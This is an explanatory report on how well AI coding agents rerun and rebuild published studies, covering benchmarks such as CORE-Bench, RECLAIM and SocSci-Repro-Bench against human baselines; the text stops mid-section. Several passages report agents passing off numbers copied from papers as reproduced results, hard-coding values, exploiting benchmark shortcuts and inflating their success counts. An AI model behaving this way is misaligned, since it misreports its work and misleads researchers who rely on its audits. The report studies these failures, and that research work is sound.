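# How well AI coding agents replicate published research, and how far they are from producing original studies

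## What replication asks of an agent, and what a research package contains

Replication means trying to obtain a published research result again. Researchers do it to learn whether a finding is due to a mistake, an unreported choice or chance. In mostly computational fields, such as machine learning, economics and much of political science, the evidence for a finding is a dataset, the code that analyses it and the resulting numbers, so a second person can in principle repeat the whole study on a computer. Few people do, because checking one paper properly can take days or months. AI coding agents, which are language models that can write and run code, have begun to do this work, and researchers have been building tests of how well they do it since at least 2024.

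An agent that can replicate a study has many of the skills needed to produce one. It can install software, clean data, fit a model, draw figures and write up the results, and its output may look much like a new paper. Whether that output counts as new research depends on how much of the work the agent did itself rather than took from the original study.

### Coding agents and scaffolds

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model itself only produces text, so it writes a request for an action, such as reading a file or running a script. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next action. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, standing instructions and memory. The choice of scaffold affects performance. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer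 and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rebuild social science results, and it scored better in one scaffold than in two others.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, divides the loop into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Memory is the weak point in long jobs because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. When a session fills up, Claude Code summarizes the earlier conversation, and detailed instructions from the start can be lost.

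A run from Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, shows the loop at work. RECLAIM is a benchmark of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, with a deliberately thin scaffold of seven tools, among them a command line, a file editor and a command that runs code on a graphics processor (GPU). In this run the agent, which used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to recover a result about LayerNorm Scaling, a change to the normalisation layers of a language model. The paper reports a perplexity of 25.76 with the change and 26.73 without it. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

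The agent downloaded the paper's code, installed the libraries and tried to build the model with the paper's method switched on. The program crashed with an error about an undefined variable. The agent compared the released model file with the copy in the supplementary material and found that the program converted the setting's name to lower case, "lns", and then tested whether it equalled "LNS". The test always failed, so the released script could not use the method even though the code for it was in the file. The agent corrected two comparisons and confirmed that the model's outputs now differed from those of the unmodified version before training it on a GPU.

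The trained model reached a perplexity of 24.93, and the language model that graded the run accepted this as a reproduction, with 8 points out of 10. But the comparison model, without the change, reached 25.07, so the method's advantage was 0.14 points, compared with 0.97 in the paper. The grader recorded the smaller advantage as a disclosed deviation, since the agent had trained each version only once and results vary with the random starting point. The target was a single perplexity figure, and a run can match such a figure while giving much weaker support for the claim behind it.

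### Levels of difficulty

The difficulty of a replication depends mainly on what the replicator starts with. If the replicator has the original code and data, the task is a *rerun*. Most of the work is repairing software problems, such as missing packages, broken file paths and incompatible library versions, because the code already specifies every analytic choice. Machine learning has an intermediate case, in which authors release code and data but not the trained model. The agent then has to retrain the model, which Salunkhe and colleagues treat as a separate difficulty tier.

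In a *reimplementation*, the replicator has the paper's text and data and writes new code. In Kohler and colleagues' strict version, one language model extracts a description of the methods from the paper, and a second step blanks every number in the results tables. The agent sees neither the paper nor the original code, and writes one script per table to fill in the blanks. Reimplementation is difficult because papers leave out details. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), whose tasks involve rebuilding a figure without seeing the original plot, describes a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it, so the agent has to work out the missing details by experiment. A harder variant also withholds the prepared dataset, and the replicator must reassemble it from public sources such as census files.

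A *new-data replication* tests a claim on data that the original study did not use. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) includes 39 such cases from the social and behavioural sciences and leaves the agent to find the data. When a replication reuses the original data, a different number points to an error, an omission in the paper or ordinary variation between runs. With new data, it may also mean that the claim is false or holds only for the people and years originally studied.

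An *extension* keeps a published design and adds years, cases, outcomes or methods. Reanalysing the same data under other defensible choices, which social scientists call a robustness check, also counts as an extension. The added part has no published number to match. An *original study* starts from a broad topic or from nothing, and the agent has to find the question, the data and the design, and decide when a result is worth reporting.

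Researchers have not settled on names for these levels. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifiability in machine learning, follows the Association for Computing Machinery, which uses "reproducibility" to mean that an independent team gets the reported results with the authors' own code and data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "replicability" for teams that write their own code. Kohler and colleagues also do this but call it "reproduction", because they reserve "replication" for new data, as *ReplicatorBench* does. Two abstracts can therefore report that agents "replicate" papers when the tasks have little in common. The terms "rerun", "reimplementation" and "new-data replication" are clearer because they indicate what the replicator started with, and "replication" can then cover all three.

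### The parts of a research package

A research package is a manuscript together with the data, code, logs and results that are meant to support it. These files are based on a research question and a design, which is the choice of sample, variables, comparison and statistical model. The design may be visible only in the code.

Social scientists use the narrower term "replication package" for the data and code that authors post with an article. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 recent papers in those fields. Nearly all came with cleaned data and the code for the final analysis, but only about 30% also included the raw data and the cleaning code. Without both, someone rerunning the analysis has to accept earlier decisions about which records to drop and how to define variables, and can't see how they were made.

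A research package also includes logs, which journal readers seldom see. Each RECLAIM run produces a list of commands, a transcript of the agent's actions, a record of software versions and any patches to the authors' code, and a report comparing each measured value with the paper's. The agent can write to the folder containing these files and could alter them, so Salunkhe and colleagues instruct the grader to treat everything in it as unverified.

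| Part | Rerun | Reimplementation | New-data replication | Extension | Original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | authors | authors | authors | mostly authors | agent |
| Design | authors | authors, as far as the text states it | authors, with adaptations | authors, plus the agent's changes | agent |
| Data | authors | authors, or rebuilt from public sources | agent | authors, agent or both | agent |
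| Code | authors, plus repairs | agent | agent, sometimes from the authors' code | authors, agent or both | agent |
| Published number to check against | yes | yes | yes, from other data | only for the part that stays the same | none |
| Logs and write-up | agent | agent | agent | agent | agent |

The row for the published number is easy to overlook. A replicator who knows the paper's answer can use it to tell a bug from a finding and to decide when to stop looking for bugs. The replicator also has some assurance that the question was worth asking, since reviewers and editors have already thought so.

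### Looking new, being new and being correct

A package is *novel-seeming* if it looks new to a reader who has not searched the literature or inspected the evidence. A reader can make that judgement in minutes, but the package may still be unoriginal or wrong. Someone who would recognise the same idea under another name has to search earlier work to find out whether it is new. Checking whether it is correct is a separate task, which involves opening the code and data, tracing the numbers and asking whether the design supports the conclusion.

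Whether a result is correct and whether it is new are separate questions. A careful analysis may reach a correct result that looks new to an outsider but that specialists have known for twenty years. A faithful rerun is not meant to be new. An invented result is very likely to be new, because nobody else will have found it. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MLReplicate, a benchmark that graded 45 manuscripts from six autonomous research systems. Its automated review accepted ten of them, and human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten.

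### How often humans succeed

Agents' scores mean little without a human baseline, and people often fail at the same kind of task. The usual baseline for machine learning comes from *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019). Raff tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). He counted a paper as a success if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He allowed some slack, so a method reported as 700 times faster could pass at 300 times faster.

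This figure should be applied to agents with care. One person did all the work, on papers that interested him, many of which described well-known algorithms covered in lecture notes. He had no deadline, and his longest attempt took four and a half years, off and on. Raff also wrote to authors about 50 papers. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers for which he got a reply, but only one of the other 24. An agent in a sealed test environment cannot contact authors. Raff notes that a reply may also have raised his motivation, so the difference cannot be attributed to the information alone. He rarely suspected that a result was false, and blamed most failures on unclear notation, missing steps and unreported settings.

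The best-known recent figure for reruns comes from the Institute for Replication, a network that organises checks of published social science. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and several hundred co-authors (2024) examined results from 110 papers in leading economics and political science journals, and reported that over 85% could be reproduced from the original data and code. Repairing file paths and installing missing packages did not count against a paper. The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, so code that reproduces a published number can still be wrong.

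The 85% figure comes from favourable conditions. All 12 journals require authors to share data and code and enforce the rule, and nine of them run their own checks before publication. The *Nature* version, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, says the sample might give "an optimistic upper bound". Earlier studies, using varying definitions, had found rates between 14% and 43%. In the same project, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction when teams made other reasonable choices in analysing the same data, and 87% did when teams brought in new data.

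Results from a broader sample are less encouraging. SCORE, a programme with 865 researchers and funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, drew on papers from 2009 to 2018 across the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Where authors shared both data and code, analysts reproduced 91% of papers at least approximately and 77% precisely. Where analysts had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources, the rates fell to 38% and 11%. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, an accepted manuscript by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), gives rates of 73% and 43% for papers with data but no code, though from only about 22 papers. Missing files may not explain the whole decline, because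 each group contains different papers and authors who share nothing may also keep worse records. Still, the rates fall in the order that the levels of difficulty would predict.

SCORE teams replicated 49% of 164 papers on new data. Counted by claim, the rate was 55% (151 of 274), according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). Both rates are far below the Institute for Replication's 87%, but they aren't directly comparable with it because the Institute's teams reanalysed single estimates, with additions such as a later wave of a survey, while SCORE teams ran new tests of older claims from a much wider range of fields.

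These percentages don't transfer directly to agent benchmarks, because benchmark builders choose their papers differently. Kohler and colleagues used 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had already classed as fully reproducible, so the human rerun rate on that set is 100% by construction. Nobody has reproduced RECLAIM's 100 papers by hand on the same computers, so for the 76 runs in which an agent executed a faithful pipeline but missed the target, Salunkhe and colleagues cannot separate the agent's errors from random variation and differences in hardware.

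## Rerunning a study from its released code and data

An agent usually starts a rerun with the README, the text file where authors explain their materials. It looks there for the entry point, the script that starts the analysis. It then rebuilds the software environment, runs the code, finds the right number in the output and compares it with the target.

### The steps of a rerun

Rebuilding the environment a study ran in is difficult because software keeps changing after the paper comes out. Version 2 of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, dropped a function that older scripts call, so those scripts now crash. An agent can install the old version or rewrite the line that calls the function. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a rerun of a study on carbon taxes and the yellow vest protests. The agent kept failing under a current version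 of R, a statistics language, and succeeded only after switching to an older one.

Other obstacles come from the author's computer. Scripts point to folders under "C:/Users/" that exist only there, or they call functions of RStudio, a graphical editor that isn't running when an agent works from the command line. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, list both among the reasons one agent's reruns failed. Some obstacles are unrelated to the study. In one of Nadgir and colleagues' machine learning tasks, the name of the agent's working folder was so long that the addresses the program's processes use to exchange data exceeded a 108-byte limit. In several runs, agents identified the problem and made the program load its data in a single process.

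Nadgir and colleagues counted 122 obstacles in 25 sessions where a person supervised an agent. Of these, 74 arose during setup, 40 during execution and only 8 while extracting or reporting results. Mistakes at this last stage are harder to notice, though, because nothing crashes. In a task on drug sensitivity, GPT-5.4 computed four accuracy scores correctly and then reported the wrong one. Nadgir and colleagues also sorted 56 failed benchmark runs by cause. The most common cause was a wrong metric or computation, with 18 cases, although 14 of them came from a single scaffold.

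The final comparison needs a rule for how close is close enough, since programs that use random numbers give slightly different results each time. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, ran each study three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

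where t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With three runs t is about 4.3, so the interval extends roughly five standard deviations to each side. That is generous to results that vary. When all three runs agree exactly, s is zero and the interval has no width at all, which later caused trouble.

### CORE-Bench and its solution

CORE-Bench has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, each at three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. At the medium level, it receives a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for automatically rebuilding the software environment. At the hard level, the closest to ordinary practice, it receives the code, the data and a README. The agent answers questions about results, such as a model's test accuracy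 or a correlation shown in a plot, and gets credit for a paper only if every answer is correct.

Siegel and colleagues took the papers from CodeOcean, a site where researchers deposit code with the environment it needs. They kept studies that ran in under 45 minutes from a simple command and gave stable results, so that they could verify all 90 themselves. Papers picked at random from journals would be harder to rerun.

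When CORE-Bench launched in September 2024, the best agent was GPT-4o in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. On the 45 papers that Siegel and colleagues had set aside for testing, it solved 60% of the easy tasks, 58% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. The same model solved under 7% of the hard tasks in AutoGPT, the general-purpose scaffold they had adapted to make CORE-Agent. Agents often tried repeatedly to install the same library until they ran out of budget. On the other 45 papers, raising the limit from $4 to $10 per task increased GPT-4o's score only from 26% to 31%.

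Fifteen months later, in December 2025, the developers declared the benchmark solved in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. When they tested Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, it scored 42% on the hard tasks. Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and it scored 78%. After the developers corrected the grading by hand, the score rose to 95%, with two tasks failed. Their leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the cost of the whole run as $87, or about $2 per paper, which makes it affordable to check whole literatures.

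The step from 42% to 78% came from the scaffold alone. The leaderboard has hard-level scores for four Claude models in both scaffolds, before any correction by hand:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Claude Code helped three of the models and hurt Opus 4.1. The developers were unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered stronger ones.

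In later measurements, the scaffold's effect looks less regular. In 2026, Nadgir and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 on a corrected version of the benchmark and measured 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 8, but both the tasks and the grading had changed. Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent (100%) than in Claude Code (92%), but CORE-Agent had five hours per task and Claude Code only 45 minutes. In one of its failures, Claude Code had already computed the right answer when time ran out. GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold. It failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but solved every one of them in at least one other scaffold. A score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the time limit, so a low score is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

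The rise from 78% to 95% came instead from correcting for errors in the benchmark. Where the three manual runs had agreed exactly, the grading script rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Some questions had more than one reasonable answer. One paper needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked, so nobody could have solved it. These errors dated from 2024, but they hardly mattered when agents solved only a fifth of the tasks, because few runs got far enough to encounter them. Once agents solve most of a benchmark, the remaining failures need to be checked by hand before they are treated as limits of the agents.

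### Shortcuts, reliability and help to human users

Grading errors had unfairly lowered the agents' scores, and Nadgir and colleagues also looked for flaws that inflated them. They used a language model to flag suspicious steps in the logs, then read the flagged runs themselves. They found 20 tasks that an agent could answer without properly rerunning the study, often because the results were already in a file. In one task, the agent could count rows in a spreadsheet. In another, it could guess the label of a blue line because the plotting library assigns colours in a fixed order.

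They removed or repaired these tasks, along with others that contained errors, and added ten new ones. The revised benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. The best agent solved all 39 and several others missed only one, so shortcuts had not been the main reason for the earlier high scores.

Nadgir and colleagues assembled 19 more tasks to test whether the agents could handle unfamiliar fields. Most came from engineering and physics, with a few from economics and computer science. Twelve configurations of Codex CLI scored between 84% and 100%. With so few tasks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 83%. The tasks keep the original benchmark's format, so they test new subject matter more than messier archives.

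The agents judged their own work poorly. Nadgir and colleagues ran five models in Codex CLI five more times each and asked the agent after every task how confident it was. On average, the answers were right 93% of the time, but the stated confidence was only 32%. Agents reported less confidence when more of their commands had failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the final answer was right. Someone who reruns hundreds of papers with such an agent therefore can't use its stated confidence to decide which results to check by hand.

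After an error, runs in which the agent found and fixed the fault in the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for runs in which it abandoned that code and wrote its own. The gap was about the same on the 26 papers where agents had tried both, so harder papers probably don't account for it. Rewriting the code turns a rerun into a partial reimplementation. *From Reproduction to Replication*, by Kim, Wilf and colleagues, introduces a benchmark that covers the range between rerunning and reimplementing a study by giving agents varying amounts of the original code.

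Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment on whether agents save researchers time. Five co-authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They had up to three hours per session and used GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI in half of the 50 sessions. After adjusting for the paper and the person, manual sessions lasted 2.1 times as long as assisted ones. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the time limit and none of the assisted ones did.

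In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did everything after the initial launch. In the other six, people had to step in, for instance when the agent ran the code on the wrong sample of the data. One agent worked out that training all 40 models in a study would take more than ten days, so it stopped to ask the researcher, and they agreed to use models the authors had already trained.

The experiment is better evidence of speed than of accuracy. Assisted sessions reached the published value, within tolerance, in 18 of 25 cases, compared with 15 of 25 for manual sessions, but five of the manual sessions failed only because time ran out. Among sessions that finished, the success rates were almost the same. The participants also knew which condition they were in and had a stake in the paper, which Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias.

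### SocSci-Repro-Bench

A rerun can fail because of the agent or because of the materials. Alizadeh and colleagues designed SocSci-Repro-Bench to distinguish these two causes. They collected 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication, ran each paper's code three times by hand, and kept only the results that matched the published ones every time. For example, they dropped a value from a study of vaccine misinformation because the three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38.

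This left 211 tasks that a person had shown to be solvable. The benchmark also includes ten that nobody could solve because the data were missing. One study on cheating in surveys, for instance, came with its German sample but not its American one. The correct answer in such cases is "No Data". The benchmark's 221 tasks therefore measure how well agents handle working materials, not how much of social science is reproducible.

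Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent three times and averaged the results. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of tasks correctly, and for 78.0% of papers it got every task right. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex reached 62.1% and 35.8%. Much of the gap came from code that Codex failed to get running, which left it with no answer for 17.8% of tasks, while Claude Code always produced one. Both agents recognised all ten cases of missing data.

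This result is not a general ranking of the two products, because on CORE-Bench v1.1 GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI scored 97%, above Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at 92%. Nadgir and colleagues gave their agents full web access, which Alizadeh and colleagues blocked. Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the two agents different instructions. Codex scored only 47% with Claude Code's prompt, so they wrote it a longer one that told it to build a new script and to translate any code for Stata, a commercial statistics program, into R. The longer prompt helped, but it also pushed Codex towards the kind of rewriting that went badly on CORE-Bench, which may have made it fail some tasks.

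#### Checks for memorised answers

A language model could give a paper's published number without running anything if its training data included the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing titles, authors' names and result files from the folders, then checked whether it had happened anyway.

Two checks tested whether the agents were relying on memory. The first compared scores on papers from before and after the end of each model's training data. Claude Code scored 93% on the older papers and 96% on the newer ones, and Codex scored about 63% on both. The second was to ask the agents to identify each paper. Claude Code gave the right title, authors, journal and year for 11% of the papers, and Codex for none. Neither result suggests that the agents were relying on memory, although a model could have memorized a finding without being able to name its source.

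In a further test on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex answered everything correctly when the original titles and authors' names were left in. Without them, Claude Code fell to 89% of tasks and Codex to 77%. Alizadeh and colleagues concluded that the agents had been retrieving or inferring some answers from the names. Names and titles can also help an agent navigate a folder, which may explain part of the drop. Either way, scores on benchmarks that leave the names in, as the original CORE-Bench does, are probably somewhat too high.

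#### What happened when agents saw the paper

Someone rerunning a study normally has the paper. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the paper to the folder, overall scores rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex. Codex in particular left fewer tasks unanswered, perhaps because the text made the files easier for it to interpret.

The effect was reversed on the ten tasks with missing data. Over three runs of each task, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 63% (11 wrong answers out of 30) and Codex's from 100% to 90% (3 out of 30). The agents tended to take the number from the paper and report it as if they had reproduced it. These counts are small, but this is a serious mistake for an agent used as an auditor, because the audit should have found the missing data.

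Alizadeh and colleagues then gave the agents the paper and told them to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the published ones. Codex gave 12 wrong answers out of 30 on the missing-data tasks. Claude Code gave 9, slightly fewer than with the paper alone, so access to the paper seems to have been enough to cause the problem for Claude Code.

Over all 221 tasks, Codex's score rose to 74%, and it answered almost all of them. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the pressure to reach a result made it persist through errors. But on the solvable tasks the published number is the correct answer, so an agent that copied it would get the same credit as one that ran the code. An auditor can avoid this problem by withholding the paper until the agent has reported its numbers, though a few more runs would fail.

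### When the data are out of reach

Almost all the studies in both benchmarks use data that anyone can download. Biomedical data is often not public, because patient records are confidential. O'Connell's *ClaroAI-Bench* covers 35 papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in areas from genomics to clinical records. The agent, Claude Code, had to find the data and code itself before running the analysis. It reproduced 20 of the 33 papers that had a computational result, or 61%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 42% to 76%.

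Access accounted for much of the variation in reproducibility. O'Connell scored each paper on how easy it was to find and obtain the data, get the code and rebuild the environment. These scores predicted fairly well whether the results could be reproduced (a rank correlation of 0.68). Papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high on reproducibility as restricted ones. Better models can help repair broken scripts, but researchers would still need to sign data-use agreements to get restricted data, such as hospital records.

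### What a matching number proves

A successful rerun shows that the released code, applied to the released data, yields the reported number. This rules out some problems, such as a missing file or a copying error in a table, and gives later researchers working code to build on. Siegel and colleagues state that CORE-Bench measures only whether agents can reproduce the code's output, not whether the paper's results are correct.

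Judging whether the output supports a paper's findings is a separate skill from running the code. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), the agent receives a social science paper with its data and code and rates how well they reproduce the major findings, on a scale from 1 to 4. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best agent in 2025 rated 36.6% of papers correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models tested were well behind those in the 2026 studies, so this score is weak evidence of what current agents could do.

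A match also doesn't show that the analysis is right, since the code may contain errors like those the Institute for Replication's teams found. A script that treats missing incomes as zeros will return the same wrong coefficient on every computer. If the authors released only cleaned data, the mistake may not be visible in the code.

Agents may be able to help with this kind of checking too. Given only anonymised code and data, Claude Code correctly inferred 73.5% of the research questions that human annotators had identified in the SocSci-Repro-Bench papers, and Codex inferred 70%. Inferring what a script is meant to find out is a first step towards checking whether it does so. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test whether agents can do that check, and a rerun doesn't require it.

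## Rebuilding a study from the text of the paper

An agent that lacks the authors' code has to write its own from the description in the paper. It reads the methods, works out which data and steps produced the result, programs those steps, runs them and compares the output with the published number. Language models are good at the programming. Working out the data and steps is harder, because authors write for readers who know how such analyses are usually done, and so leave many choices unstated. The agent has to guess them, and two reasonable guesses can lead to different results.

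### What authors leave out

Small omissions in a paper can spoil a result. In an April 2026 study, Kohler and colleagues had agents rebuild 48 social science papers. One article did not explain how its data recorded party affiliation. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 assumed that the value 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, correctly assumed 200. Another article reported an F-statistic, a common regression diagnostic, without naming the version. The original analysis had used the Kleibergen–Paap version from a Stata command. Claude Code used the version offered by a Python library, while GPT-5.4 programmed the right formula itself.

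Differences between programming languages add to the problem. More than half of the 48 papers used Stata, and none used Python, the language the agents worked in. A default setting that a Stata user never thinks to mention may differ in a Python library. Machine learning papers leave out other details, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps or how images were cropped.

A paper's text and code can also disagree. In one RECLAIM paper on predicting links in networks, the text gives a setting called gamma as 0.9, but the training script never passes that value on, so the released code trains with 0.5 and raises no error. After the agent fixed this, five training runs averaged 98.90, compared with the published 98.89, so the published number probably came from training with 0.9.

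For their benchmark AutoExperiment (June 2025), Kim and colleagues took working code from four machine learning papers and removed varying numbers of functions, up to five. The agent had to rewrite the missing functions from the paper's description before running the experiment. With more functions missing, the agent had to guess more and the task became harder.

Agents should succeed less often when they have to restore more functions, partly because errors compound. If an agent has a 40% chance of restoring each function correctly, independent of the others, it should restore both of two functions in 16% of attempts and all of five in about 1%. Raising the chance to 90% per function would raise the success rate on five functions to 59%, so better models can improve quickly on long tasks.

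### Machine learning papers in three tiers

RECLAIM (September 2026) covers both reruns and reimplementations, and sorts papers into tiers by what their authors released. Salunkhe and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and used a language model to look for each paper's code, data and trained models. It could fully classify 687 of them. Of these, 33% had released all three (the Run tier), 44% lacked only the trained model (Retrain) and 13% lacked code (Reimplement). The rest had no experiments or depended on something unavailable. The final benchmark has 34 Run papers and 33 in each of the other tiers, all checked by hand.

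For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues fixed in advance the result that an agent had to reproduce. They chose the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the main claim. One Run-tier paper introduces SharpZO, a way to adapt an image-and-text model without the usual backward pass through the network. The agent's target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, after training on 16 examples per class. The experiment should take about four minutes on an H100, a GPU common in data centres.

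The agent receives the paper, the target value and links to whatever the authors released, but has to work out the experimental settings itself. It succeeds if an experiment it ran gives a value within the authors' stated tolerance, or within 5% of the target if they stated none. For SharpZO, the 5% rule would accept anything from about 75.4% to 83.4%. Most targets are single values like SharpZO's, and most of the others require the agent to beat a baseline or clear a threshold. Each paper comes with a budget of 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours, depending on its estimated needs.

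A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audits the run. It traces each reported number to the command that produced it and checks that the agent used the right data and settings. It can recalculate scores from saved outputs but doesn't repeat the experiment. It scores each run from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction. A run gets a zero if it reports a number copied from the paper or written directly into the code. The auditor gave 55 runs a zero for copied or hard-coded numbers or for reports that contradicted their own evidence.

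Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. If their verdicts are taken as correct, the auditor was sometimes wrong, and its "reproduced" verdicts had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts that were right with the share of reproduced runs it found, and a perfect score is 1. The automated judge of PaperBench, another benchmark that withholds the authors' code, has a similar reported score of 0.83.

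The four agents reproduced the target in 73 of 400 attempts, or 18%:

| Model | Run | Retrain | Reimplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |

Each agent tried each paper only once, so small differences mean little. The gap between 15% and 12% in the last column amounts to a single paper. DeepSeek's fall from 41% to 12% is too large to attribute to chance, but the tiers contain different papers, and authors who release no code may also describe their methods less fully.

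Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. They tested three open-weight models that they could run on their own cluster and a fourth model from Meta, all in the same minimal scaffold. The 15% is therefore not an estimate of what the best agents of 2026 could do.

#### How the attempts failed

In 76 runs the agent carried out the right experiment but missed the target. The most common outright mistake, in 63 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Well over half of these runs were in the Reimplement tier. For example, in a paper on recognising rare image classes, the published accuracy for a standard baseline is 61.4%. MiniMax-M2.7 programmed the same baseline and got 54.2%. This was a clear sign that the code had a fault before the new method was added, but the agent kept building on it. Its best result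 for the full method was 40.8%, against a target of 65.9%. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method usually checked the rebuilt part against a published figure before spending GPU time on it.

In another 46 runs the agent ran the wrong experiment. One paper without code describes a new rule for updating a compressed image classifier during training. Muse Spark 1.2 programmed the rule as printed and got 11.8% accuracy after two passes through the data, barely better than guessing among ten classes. A standard optimiser got 83.3%, so the agent switched to it, reached 89.3% at the required compression and reported success because the target was 79.0%. The auditor gave the run zero because the agent had trained the model with the kind of method the authors argue against. The printed rule may have failed because of an error in the agent's code or a detail missing from the paper, but the agent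 stopped before finding out which.

The agents' own counts of successful reproductions were unreliable, some too high and others too low. MiniMax reported 43 and the auditor confirmed 10, while DeepSeek reported 19 and the auditor confirmed 27.

### Stopping early

Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their GPU budget. Across all 400 attempts, the agents used 1,888 of the 10,208 available GPU hours. The budgets were about 2.2 times the estimated need, and the agents used only about two fifths of that estimate. On the 12 most compute-intensive papers, they used 6% of the budget and succeeded in one of 48 attempts.

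In one attempt, for example, MiniMax-M2.7 trained a model that solves arithmetic word problems and got 39% of the answers right, compared with about 46% in the paper. It had 31 hours left and considered another run on the full test set, which would have taken about 2 hours, but decided against it. It reported the shortfall honestly, and the auditor scored the attempt as a partial reproduction. A researcher with that much time left would probably have looked for the cause.

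This behaviour also occurs outside RECLAIM. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild computer programs by observing what the programs do. In MirrorCode, 97.4% of runs ended before the agent had used half of its text allowance.

Unspent budget doesn't prove that more work would have helped, because an agent that has misread the method will fail however much of its budget it uses. But there is some evidence that effort matters. In Kohler and colleagues' study, the most accurate agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, took more than twice as many actions as the other agents and spent many more of them reading files. The same model did worse in two scaffolds where it worked less. The scaffolds also differ in other ways, so effort may be only part of the explanation.

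### Social science papers without their code

Kohler and colleagues gave their agents the data and a methods description but hid the published numbers, because agents that could see the results in early versions of the system often copied them. They tested seven combinations of model and scaffold, using GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.

Most of the comparisons concern regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one variable is associated with another. The agents got the sign right for between 78% and 91% of the coefficients they produced, and the best three were above 85%. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. Kohler and colleagues also measured how far each coefficient b was from the original, in units of the original standard error (SE):

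|b(agent) − b(paper)| / SE(paper)

A value below 1.96 means the agent's estimate lies inside the original 95% confidence interval. The best agent achieved this for over 80% of its coefficients, and the worst for more than half. Some of the large misses were harmless differences in units, such as dollars versus cents.

These rates leave out coefficients that the agent never produced. The best agent produced 81% of the coefficients, so its 91% for correct signs would fall to about 74% if the missing ones counted as errors. Whole tables were harder to reproduce. The best agents reproduced just over a fifth of tables almost exactly, with an average error of 2% or less, and came within 20% on more than 60% of tables.

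Running an agent again often changed the numbers. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers. For more than 80% of tables, the grade moved by at most one letter, but about half of the coefficients differed between runs by more than the original margin of error. One run of an agent is weak evidence about any single coefficient.

#### Who was at fault

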